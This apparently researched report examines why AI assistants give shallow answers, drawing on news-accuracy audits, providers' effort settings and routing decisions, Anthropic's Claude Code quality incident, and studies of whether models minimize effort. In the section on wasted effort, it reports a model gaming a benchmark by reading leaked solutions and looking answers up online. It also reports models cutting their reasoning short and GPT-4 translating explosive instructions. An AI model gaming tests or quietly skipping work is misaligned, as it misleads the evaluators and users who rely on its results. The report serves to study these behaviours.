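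Individual products changed more than the averages suggest. Gemini's rate of significant problems with context fell from 36% to 5% in the BBC data, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve in accuracy. In NewsGuard's tests, Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated 46.67% of them a year later, according to The Decoder. That is 14 of 30 responses, from ten claims with three prompts each, so two or three difficult claims could change the figure substantially.

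The failure rate NewsGuard measured fell from 35% in August 2025 to just over 28% in January 2026. This probably isn't enough to establish a trend, because the company chooses new claims for each round and had added an eleventh chatbot. The news itself can also affect the rate. In June 2025 it was 40%, which NewsGuard blamed on breaking stories about which reliable information was scarce or late.

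Many of the older figures describe products that companies have since replaced. The Tow Center's 94% comes from a test version of Grok 3, and the EBU's 76% of answers with a significant problem comes from Gemini running on its 2.5 Flash model. By February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues were testing Grok 4 and Gemini 3. These models scored high on same-day news, so it is unreasonable to cite the 2025 audits as evidence that current assistants usually get the news wrong. However, the test used multiple-choice questions, which are easier than open ones because the right answer is among the options.

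Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an account of that study, also reports that accuracy fell sharply whenever a question's premise was slightly off. NPR's results from July 2026 look better. Half of its questions assumed that a false story was true, and every chatbot rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed one of its own monasteries. Both findings can be right, because fact-checkers had already examined the stories NPR used, so a search could find a correction. When a question about that morning's news contains a small error, there may be no page that corrects it, and the assistant then has to notice the mismatch itself.

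Audits can also change the products they measure. After NPR sent Microsoft the failed queries, Bing no longer generated an AI summary for them, and Google said that it had already updated some responses. Anyone who repeated those queries would find fewer failures, even if the assistants' research on other questions was as shallow as before.

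## Developers' records of cost and effort decisions

An auditor sees only an assistant's answers, but the company that runs the assistant sets its level of effort and sometimes publishes that decision. Help pages, release notes and developer documentation record default settings, substitute models and some of the reasons for them. These records are good evidence of what a company changed but weaker evidence of why, since the company has an interest in presenting its reasons favorably.

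### Who pays for another search

Language models process text in small units called tokens, and each one costs the provider money. Suppose a customer's assistant processes $T$ tokens in a month at a cost of $k$ each. If the customer pays a flat fee $F$, the provider keeps

$$F - kT$$

and if the customer pays a price $p$ per token, it keeps

$$(p-k)T$$

An extra token therefore costs the provider $k$ under a subscription and earns it $p-k$ under metered pricing. If a careful answer to the bridge question costs five cents to produce and a quick one costs one cent, a subscriber who asks 300 such questions a month costs the provider either $15 or $3. The $12 difference is most of a $20 subscription fee. When a developer pays by the token, the provider earns more if the assistant does more work, including work that achieves nothing.

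Usage limits reduce this conflict. In its Claude chat app, Anthropic measures each customer's limit in tokens. A customer who always reaches the limit costs the company about the same at any level of effort, and gets more tasks done if each one uses fewer tokens. Lower effort therefore saves the company money only on customers who stay below their limit. Poor answers can also cost it money if customers have to ask again, and customers who get too many may leave. The incentive to reduce effort still exists, but it doesn't show what any company did.

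### Effort settings

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* describes five effort levels, from low to max. The setting affects everything the model writes, including its reasoning and tool calls. At lower levels, the model makes fewer tool calls and combines several operations into one. According to the page, in long agent prompts at low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, is more likely to skip searches or checks, or to stop early. For detailed web search with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic recommends the second-highest level.

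Anthropic's *Effort* describes the clearest published link between a setting and shallow research. A developer who chose low effort to save money would get some of the behaviour users complain about, even with no fault in the model. The setting is described as a behavioural signal, not a strict budget, so a model at low effort may still do extensive work on a difficult problem. Developers can also set a hard limit on the total text the model produces.

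Most users never choose a level, so the default matters more than the range. A May 2026 copy of the same documentation shows that Anthropic set the default to high. By November, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 defaulted to medium, while the other models stayed at high. A developer who switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying a level would therefore run one level lower. The newer model may do more at medium than the older one did at high, so the research would not necessarily be worse.

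OpenAI made a similar change for paying ChatGPT users on 17 September 2025, when it added a control for how long GPT-5 thinks, according to a copy of its release notes on the website Devicebase. The new default, Standard, replaced the longer Extended setting that Plus subscribers had used. OpenAI presented this as giving users more control, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a new 'thinking' control* relates it to a common complaint that GPT-5 was too slow. The change also made the average answer cheaper, which is compatible with both explanations.

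By October 2026, the available levels depended on the subscription. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists Medium and High for Plus subscribers and adds Extra High for the more expensive plans. Users on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, get none of these. They can press a Think button for harder questions, but it runs GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI describes as the fastest and lowest-cost model of its family.

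### Routing and substitute models

A company can also save work by sending a question to a cheaper model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include measured correctness, how often users switch models and which responses they prefer. Training on users' preferences could give the router the weaknesses of human ratings.

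*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the routing switcher malfunctioned when GPT-5 launched, so some thin answers from those days may have been due to a fault rather than an attempt to save money.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped routing questions from Free and Go users to reasoning models automatically. OpenAI said the change would give users more control over which model they used, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, attributes the change to cost, but that is the outlet's interpretation. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a brief second-hand summary, reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% and that daily use of ChatGPT had suffered. The Decoder's *OpenAI's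 GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points to users' unwillingness to wait.

If those figures are right, the change both saved money and pleased users, so choosing the cheaper option doesn't by itself show that cost was the motive. The user gets less research on the bridge question whatever the motive was.

Subscribers who use up an allowance may also get a different model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 18 March 2026 name GPT-5.4 mini as the substitute for paying users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Users can't select this model themselves. By October, ChatGPT automatically switched subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort when they reached their weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro. If a research product worked this way, a user would get thorough reports until the quota ran out and thinner ones afterwards, perhaps on the same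 subject and the same day.

The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reports that in 2026 OpenAI also removed the limit on everyday text chats for free users. The cost of each answer matters a great deal when messages are unlimited and bring in little or no revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* criticized the company for giving free users no access to its best reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than the model it replaced. The research that free users receive may therefore have improved from one year to the next while falling further behind what the company could provide.

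### Faster answers with fewer caveats

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Fast answers, which give a quicker reply to common factual questions when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. One of OpenAI's examples is which football team has won the most Super Bowls. When a bridge opened is a similar question, and eight websites that agree on 1931 could easily produce high confidence. Users who know about the feature can turn it off.

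GPT-6, which reached paying users on 7 October 2026, can begin its answer while it is still thinking or using tools and add further findings later. This is convenient for people who read to the end, but anyone who stops after the first sentence will have an answer written before the research was finished.

In its release notes for March 2026, OpenAI also reported changing a model's tone in response to user feedback. It said an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". This is some evidence that the demand for fewer caveats reaches developers, which the studies of raters did not establish. It doesn't show that the update hid disagreement between sources, since OpenAI was also trying to make the model less declarative. The risk is that a model trained to drop unnecessary caveats will also omit one the reader needs, such as a note that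 the county record gives a different year.

### The Claude Code complaints

The most detailed account of such decisions concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In March and April 2026, users complained that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

| Change | In force in 2026 | Stated purpose | Result |
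|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorten waits during which the program seemed frozen | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Earlier reasoning deleted after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Make resuming a session faster and cheaper | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Make a wordy new model briefer | One evaluation fell by 3% |

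Anthropic chose the lower default, medium, because its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits on most tasks at that setting, and because it wanted customers' usage limits to last longer. It announced the change inside the program and later made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed at medium. It raised the default again after customers said they would rather start high and lower the effort for simple tasks.

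The bug shows the risk of reading motives into behaviour. It made the agent forget why it had started something, repeat itself and pick odd tools, which can easily look like laziness. Yet this worse work apparently took more computation. Anthropic believes the bug made customers use up their limits faster, because each deletion forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have kept in a cache.

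In the added prompt, Anthropic instructed the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. It didn't instruct the model to do less work. Anthropic tested the prompt for several weeks without seeing any harm, then found the 3% drop when it removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. An instruction about style can evidently affect the substance of the work, and a company's tests can miss the effect.

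This is Anthropic's account of its own mistakes. The company states that it never intentionally degrades its models, and it does not give saving itself money as a motive. The developer Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, took the post as confirmation that the complaints had real causes in the software around the models, but his comment relies on the same post. The account is still fairly credible because Anthropic admits to a bad tradeoff and to a bug that got past several kinds of review. It shows that product settings can make an agent seem careless while the underlying model stays the same. However, it concerns programming and contains no measurement of searches or sources, so it does not show how often such settings cause shallow research.

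### When extra effort is wasted

Providers have a good argument for modest defaults because much of the extra effort achieves nothing. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different effort levels on mathematics problems, science questions, computer terminal tasks and software repairs. Some of the researchers work for Together AI, which runs open models for developers. For each model and benchmark, they compared the cost of each effort level on the tasks that the model solved at every level.

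The highest effort level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though the usual increase was smaller. On the software repairs that GPT-5.6 Sol always solved, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest level tested. The average number of calls to the model rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and each call reprocessed the growing record of the run.

Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. On tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls without reasoning, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much.

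The cost comparison is only possible with hindsight, because Sun and colleagues selected tasks that low effort had solved, where more effort couldn't improve the result. Across all 89 terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 49.4% at low effort and 70.8% at the highest level tested. GPT-5.6 Sol peaked at 85.4% at the second-highest level and fell to 82.0% at the highest, but each task ran only once per level, so chance could explain the drop of three tasks.

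Waiting also has a cost, which Sun and colleagues estimate by adding the user's time to the bill:

$$C_{\mathrm{full}} = C_{\mathrm{API}} + \frac{w N_{\mathrm{out}}}{3600\, r}$$

Here $C_{\mathrm{API}}$ is the provider's charge, $w$ is an hourly wage, $N_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the number of tokens the model writes and $r$ is how many it writes per second. At the average American wage of $33.54, the repair for which the provider charges $1.24 costs $4.62 in total, and nearly three quarters of that is the user's time. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, which is often false. But it supports the companies' claim that speed is worth something to customers apart from any saving to the provider.

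Sun and colleagues found a better policy than any fixed effort level. The agent starts at the lowest level and retries at the highest only if an outside check finds that the first attempt failed. Compared with always using the highest level tested, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the terminal tasks from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. (The runs in this comparison differ slightly from the full set.) When the models chose a level from the task description, they did no better overall than choosing at random. That casts some doubt on routing by apparent difficulty, although OpenAI's router learns from far more feedback.

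The argument only partly applies to research, and none of the four benchmarks involved web research. A software repair either passes its tests or fails them, so an agent can find out that a low-effort attempt wasn't enough. The bridge question has no such test, so an assistant that answers 1931 at low effort gets no failure message to trigger a second attempt. Waste is also harder to define in research. At higher effort the agents spent more of their time on verification, often without changing the outcome, which is wasted work if the program already passes its tests. Looking up the county record after a website has given the right year doesn't change the answer either, but it gives the user a reason to believe it.

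GPT-5.6 Sol also took more shortcuts at higher effort. The original version of the repair benchmark left the official solutions in the project's history, and the model read the solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest level tested. After the experimenters removed the history and restricted network access, the model still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks at that highest level. Raising a research assistant's effort setting might similarly make it search harder for a page that states the answer without making it check where the answer came from.

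### Detecting a setting from outside

An outsider can look for a cost decision by keeping the model fixed and changing the conditions it runs under. The simplest test is to run the same questions at each effort setting. If the assistant finds the county record at high effort but stops at two websites at low effort, the setting accounts for the difference. The tester has to read the trajectories, because the length of an answer may say little about how much research went into it. Anthropic notes that changing the effort on Claude Opus 5 doesn't reliably shorten its visible responses.

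Another test compares the company's app with its programming interface, or API, through which developers use the model directly. The Claude Code case shows why this could work. The API was unaffected throughout, so in principle the same tasks sent through both would have revealed a gap. In practice the gap may be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each service needs about

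$$n = \frac{7.84\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. A fall from 60% to 50% takes about 380 runs on each service, while a fall from 75% to 72% takes about 3,400. Few users could run that many, and Anthropic reports that its own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first.

A tester can also check, without grading any answers, whether two services run the same model. In one method, the tester collects many replies to the same prompts from both services and measures how similar the replies are within each service and between the two. The tester then shuffles the labels showing which service wrote each reply and repeats the calculation many times. If the real labels separate the replies better than almost all the shuffled ones, the services behave differently. The test is sensitive, but it can't identify the cause of a difference. A different system prompt or effort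 level would produce the same result as a cheaper model, so during the Claude Code episode the test might have detected a difference even though the model was unchanged.

The tester therefore has to match everything else, which is difficult from outside the company. Anthropic's support pages show that, for several models, developers can turn off thinking through the API but users can't in the Claude app. Matching effort levels by name doesn't help much either. FutureSearch notes that providers have not standardized their controls, and Anthropic warns that the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5.

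Comparisons across dates are the least reliable, because the model may also have changed. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models, so a user who repeated a question in an old chat would have been testing a different model. Thinking time is also a poor measure of effort. In *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user found that thinking time on similar tasks had dropped from 30 minutes to 10 to 15 minutes. He couldn't tell whether the model was running faster or reasoning less.

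### Cost penalties inside the model

These tests all look for a decision that the company applies to a finished model, so they would miss a penalty applied during training. Some developers disclose such penalties. According to Sun and colleagues, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for runs that exceeded a token budget set for each problem, and in agent tasks the budget included the text of tool calls. Thinking Machines Lab penalized its model Inkling for each token, at a rate tied to the effort level. DeepSeek trained different versions of DeepSeek-V4 with different length penalties, then combined the versions. An effort setting can therefore be both a product control and a trained behavior, since the model has to be trained to respond to "low" before anyone can select it.

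Outsiders can observe what a closed model does at each effort level, but not how much the developer penalized searches during training. Such a penalty would affect the model in both the app and the API, and possibly at every effort level. A tester who found no difference between the app and the API could therefore rule out a setting in the app, but not a training penalty. Detecting the penalty would require the training records or a version of the model trained without it, and normally only the developer has either.

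## Whether a language model can be said to minimize effort

Whether any model generally tends to minimize effort depends partly on what "effort" could mean for a machine. Research on people is the obvious place to start.

The linguist George Kingsley Zipf argued in *Human Behavior and the Principle of Least Effort* (1949) that people try to minimize the average work they expect to do over time. Someone who expects a sloppy answer to create more work later can therefore follow the principle by being careful now.

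Psychologists later tested the idea by having people choose between tasks. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010), Kool and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. Each card showed a coloured number, and the colour determined which of two judgements people had to make about the number. The colour changed often in one deck and rarely in the other, and people tended to choose the deck with fewer changes. In later experiments by Westbrook and colleagues, people gave up money to do an easier version of a memory task. That result is especially useful because the amount they gave up measures how much they wanted to avoid the extra effort.

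Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing explains early stopping without assuming a dislike of work. A satisficer sets a standard and takes the first option that meets it. Simon argued that people do this because they lack the information and computing power to find the best option. Someone who takes a bridge's opening date from the first website that gives one may just have a low standard.

### What could count as effort

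A language model doesn't get tired, and somebody else pays for its hardware. Another search burdens it only by taking up some of the text it can process, which matters near the limit. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) argues that neural networks have no built-in pressure towards least effort, and that their training usually doesn't add one. Preference training can even favour longer text.

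Some developers have since added training penalties for using tokens and searches. Even then, the penalty is a number that training software uses to adjust the model. After training, the model may behave as if searches were still penalized, although they no longer are.

A model could also pick up an aversion to tedious work from human writing. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. Repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, scored low. When the models had to choose between two tasks and do one, they tended to choose the one they had rated higher in a separate session. The models gave shorter and worse answers when told that a task was probably too hard and that trying would make no difference.

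This resembles the experiment with the decks of cards, but it doesn't isolate effort, because counting to a billion is dull and pointless as well as long. The models' ratings for challenge also correlated with their ratings for interest and value, and all three correlated with higher motivation. A model that minimized effort in general should have found challenging tasks less attractive. The experimenters varied how they described a task, not how heavily training had penalized it, so imitation of human writing could explain the results.

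### Four claims

"The model minimizes effort" can mean at least four things:

1. Its output looks lazy. The assistant read two websites about the bridge and stopped.
2. Its behaviour responds to a cost that training imposed. After training with a price on searches, the assistant runs fewer of them.
3. It represents the cost and weighs it against accuracy. The assistant searches more when errors matter more or searches become cheaper.
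4. The disposition extends to tasks and costs that training never priced. The assistant also skips the tests in a programming job.

The first claim could be true because the model lacks ability, has a cap on its searches or uses a poor search engine. The second would be true if training had produced a fixed habit of stopping after three searches. The third requires an agent to compare the gain from each further search with the penalty for making it, as in the reward arithmetic. Let $B$ be the value of a right answer and $k$ the penalty for a search.

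Suppose the chance of a right answer after one to five searches is 0.40, 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90, and on harder questions 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.75. Three agents that behave identically in the first row below then come apart:

| Condition | Fixed habit | Satisficer, stops at 70% | Weighs cost against accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B = 1$, $k = 0.12$ | 3 searches | 3 | 3 |
| $B = 2$, $k = 0.12$ | 3 | 3 | 4 |
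| $B = 1$, $k = 0.06$ | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Harder questions, $B = 1$, $k = 0.12$ | 3 | 5 | 4 |

For the agent in the last column, only the ratio $k/B$ matters, so doubling the value of a right answer, $B$, has the same effect as halving the penalty, $k$. Someone who saw only the first row couldn't tell the agents apart.

Adjusting the number of searches to their price doesn't by itself prove that a model represents the price. It might have memorized a suitable number for each price in its training. Testing it with new prices would help. So would finding the internal activity that tracks the price, changing it, and checking whether the number of searches changes too.

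A motive is a reason for choosing one course over another, so other reasons should be able to outweigh it. By that standard, the first two claims don't show that a model has a motive. The third does in a narrow sense, since an agent that limits its searches except when accuracy matters more has a motive to search less. The fourth claim covers more tasks but doesn't guarantee a motive, because a habit of stopping after three steps could spread to every task without the model weighing anything. A model has a general motive to minimize effort only if the third and fourth claims are both true.

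### Whether talk of motives adds anything

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to apply psychological words to a system without first settling what happens inside it. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he explains that people can predict a system's behaviour from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A person playing against a chess computer usually does best to assume that it wants to win. In Dennett's view, a system that people can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) finds a related view in the work of the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who treated goals as something observers ascribe to an agent to explain its behaviour.

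One objection to saying that a language model minimizes effort is that describing its reward already explains its behavior. If training deducted 0.1 for every search, saying that the agent "wants to save effort" repeats that fact in human terms and implies a reluctance for which there is no evidence. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has warned against describing language models with words such as "believes" and "intends" for a similar reason. The objection seems right for the tasks used in training.

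The reward used in training doesn't settle what an agent will do outside training. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses agents trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. One agent trained only on levels where the coin was at the far right. When experimenters moved the coin, this agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was. Because the goal of the game was the same for both, a description of the reward couldn't have distinguished the two agents, but saying that one "wants to reach the end" and the other "wants the coin" could.

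Attributing a motive to a model is therefore justified if the motive predicts behaviour in new settings better than the reward does. For a search agent trained only on easy questions, stopping at the first page may always have both saved searches and given the correct answer. On the bridge question, where the first page is wrong, stopping there still saves searches but gives the wrong answer.

### A test for intention

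Ward and colleagues propose a definition of intent that could make the comparison more exact. Under their definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would be just as good to the agent were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have wanted the fire if he were sure to be paid anyway. He would still have wanted it if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

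In slightly simplified notation, an agent following policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes $Y$ if there is an alternative $\hat{\pi}$ such that

$$E_{\pi}[U] \le E_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, $U$ is its utility, and $Y_\pi$ means that the outcomes stay as they would have been under $\pi$. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, and the assistant can stop now with a 40% chance of being right or spend 0.30 on searches that raise the chance to 60%. Stopping is worth 0.40 and searching 0.30, so it stops. If it were certain to keep the saving either way, searching would be worth 0.60. The saving was therefore its reason for stopping.

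Nobody can read a language model's utility directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. For the bridge question, software could charge the assistant for two searches however many it ran, and tell it so. An assistant that had stopped to save searches would then continue, while one that had stopped because it mistook the copied websites for independent sources would have no new reason to.

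A decision to stop searching can have several reasons. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes, and none of these benefits would have been enough on its own. If an assistant stops partly to use fewer searches and partly because raters liked short answers, it may still stop when searches no longer count against it.

Telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed can also affect its behavior in other ways. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognize the text or give more weight to avoiding harm, although a naive reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Similarly, a model might take "Extra searches are free" as a request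 for thorough research. Giving the same message to a copy of the model trained without a penalty for searching would help separate this effect from the effect of removing the penalty.

The two versions of the definition have been proven to agree only for agents that respond optimally to every change and change course only to gain utility. Language models approximate that standard at best. Under the behavioural version, a very wide range of adaptive systems also count as having intentions, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. Passing the test would therefore be modest evidence of a motive, though better evidence than a short trajectory.

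### Agents that work too hard

*SAAS* and the tests with a broken search tool found that search agents often do more work than a task requires, which a model that minimized effort in general shouldn't do.

High effort settings produce similar waste. Sun and colleagues conclude that the setting works like a fixed multiplier on computation, regardless of how hard the task is.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports a different result for the open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They wrote more on the kinds of problems that take people longer, with a correlation of about 0.89 across six tasks, and the effort setting barely changed this pattern or the number of tokens. The models and tasks differ from those of Sun and colleagues, so both findings may hold. Neither gives much support to a general motive to minimize effort. Writing more on hard problems is consistent with weighing effort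 against its benefits, but hard problems may also just take more steps.

A defender could reply that a high effort setting means the penalty for using tokens is low. If the penalty is close to zero, the model has little reason to stop, so waste at high effort is compatible with the second and third claims. It is harder to reconcile with the fourth, which holds that the model avoids work even when that work isn't penalized.

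Another defence is that over-searching saves a different kind of effort. Writing one more query takes few tokens, while comparing the evidence already collected may take hundreds. This may be true of some agents, and Qwen3-32B did query a broken search tool less when its reasoning mode was on. But a defender who can choose the unit of effort after seeing the behaviour can explain too little searching as saving searches and too much as saving thought. No result could then count against the claim, so a fair test has to define effort in advance.

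### An unstable word

Researchers disagree about what makes a model lazy. Ma and Liu called GPT-4o lazy after it wrote about a third of the words they asked for. *D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "lazy reasoning" for almost the opposite behavior. Its Qwen3 models, given tasks that needed several tools over several turns, wrote long passages in which they tried an idea, rejected it and tried again, without dividing the task into parts. The study counts reasoning as lazy if it has more than 300 tokens and more than three such reflections.

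In one example, Qwen3-8B used 1,616 tokens on a request. When the experimenters divided the request into three parts, the model used 799 tokens in total, about half as many, and got the right answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that models fall back on trial and error when they can't break a task down, which would make this apparent laziness a matter of inability more than of reluctance.

The label "lazy reasoning" also explains less than it seems to. Xu and colleagues call it a "posterior concept", meaning it applies after a model has failed and has reflected at length to no effect. Their measured rate of lazy reasoning counts only wrong answers, so it is partly tied to failure by definition. On multi-turn tasks that the model solved in exactly half of its attempts, right and wrong answers had similar reasoning lengths and numbers of reflections.

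### Shorter reasoning on harder puzzles

The best-known case of a model apparently giving up comes from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle, each adjustable in size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

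As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although they usually had plenty of their token allowance left. The drop in reasoning was sharpest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

An agent that weighed effort against reward would stop reasoning when more reasoning couldn't raise its chance of success, even if the penalty per token were tiny. To do this, it would need some sense that it was going to fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior on large puzzles fits this account less well, because when it failed, it often fixed on an early wrong solution and used up the rest of its token allowance.

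*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) offers another explanation, that the models were declining to write out very long answers. In someone else's repeat of the experiment, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens is enough to write out a solution for up to 12 disks, yet most models failed before reaching nine. Lawsen infers that they stopped sooner than they had to. When asked instead for a short program to print the 15-disk solution, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though this was tested in only a few trials.

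According to The Decoder, Lawsen wrote the comment partly with Claude Opus and later called it a joke full of errors. It is not an authoritative source, but readers can check some of its points. One is that the Apple study included unsolvable river-crossing puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted that analysis to smaller cases.

Their main answer to the argument about length is that the models made mistakes long before length became a problem. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, and the models typically went wrong at around the 40th. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with a limit of 30,000 tokens and found no answers cut off, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the failures. The short program isn't conclusive either, because knowing an algorithm is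 different from carrying out hundreds of its steps without a mistake.

A trained preference for brevity could still explain some of the shorter reasoning. The original prompt told models to include complete lists of moves while they reasoned, so a model that abbreviated its lists would also have written less reasoning. Such a preference would produce the sentence about not "making this too long", though people may also write sentences like that when they skip the end of a long list.

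Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reduced the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, and it used fewer tokens once it did. The drop in total tokens is ambiguous because an early mistake ends the run. But tokens per request also fell, and the researchers interpret this as the model implicitly recognizing that the task was beyond it.

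In the same study, two copies of the model that took turns choosing moves failed more often but kept using many tokens, often moving disks back and forth without end. In river-crossing puzzles, the model used the most tokens on the hardest solvable versions, where it also failed most often. A general motive to save effort wouldn't by itself explain why the same model wrote less while failing at one task and more while failing at others. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

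### An experiment that could support the strongest claim

To test for a general motive, experimenters would have to control the training. They could train three copies of one model on the same search questions, with the same reward for right answers. The first copy would face no penalty for searching. The second would face a penalty for each search, which would vary between questions. Its prompt would state the penalty and the value of a right answer. The third would face no penalty but would also learn from demonstrations as short as the second copy's runs, so it would learn to be brief without being penalized for searching.

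The experimenters would first give the second copy new prices and values. If it weighs price against value, how much it searches should depend on the ratio of the two, as in the last column of the table above. All three copies would then do kinds of work that had no price in training, such as repeating a noisy measurement, testing a program or checking a long contract. The experimenters would decide beforehand what counted as work in each task, and would confirm that every copy could do the whole job when told to.

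The strongest claim would gain support if the second copy did less of the unpenalized work than the other two, did more when mistakes were heavily penalized, and stopped skipping steps when doing so no longer saved anything. If the third copy skipped the same steps, the more likely explanation would be a habit of brevity that had spread. The experimenters could also test the claim by finding the activity inside the model that tracks the penalty for a search, suppressing it during a programming job, and seeing whether the second copy went back to running the tests. They would need to repeat the training several times, because one unusual run could produce the difference by chance.

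Several studies contain parts of this design. Ye and colleagues trained agents with a penalty on tool calls that varied with an effort tag, but this tested control over penalized calls, not unpenalized work. Everitt and colleagues measured unpenalized work, but in models whose training they didn't control. The small models in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* kept searching despite a stated price, which is some evidence that they don't weigh such a price. None of these studies trained one copy of a model with a penalty and another without it, then compared the two on work that neither had been penalized for. A company that already trains with token penalties, such as Moonshot AI, would be well placed to make that comparison.
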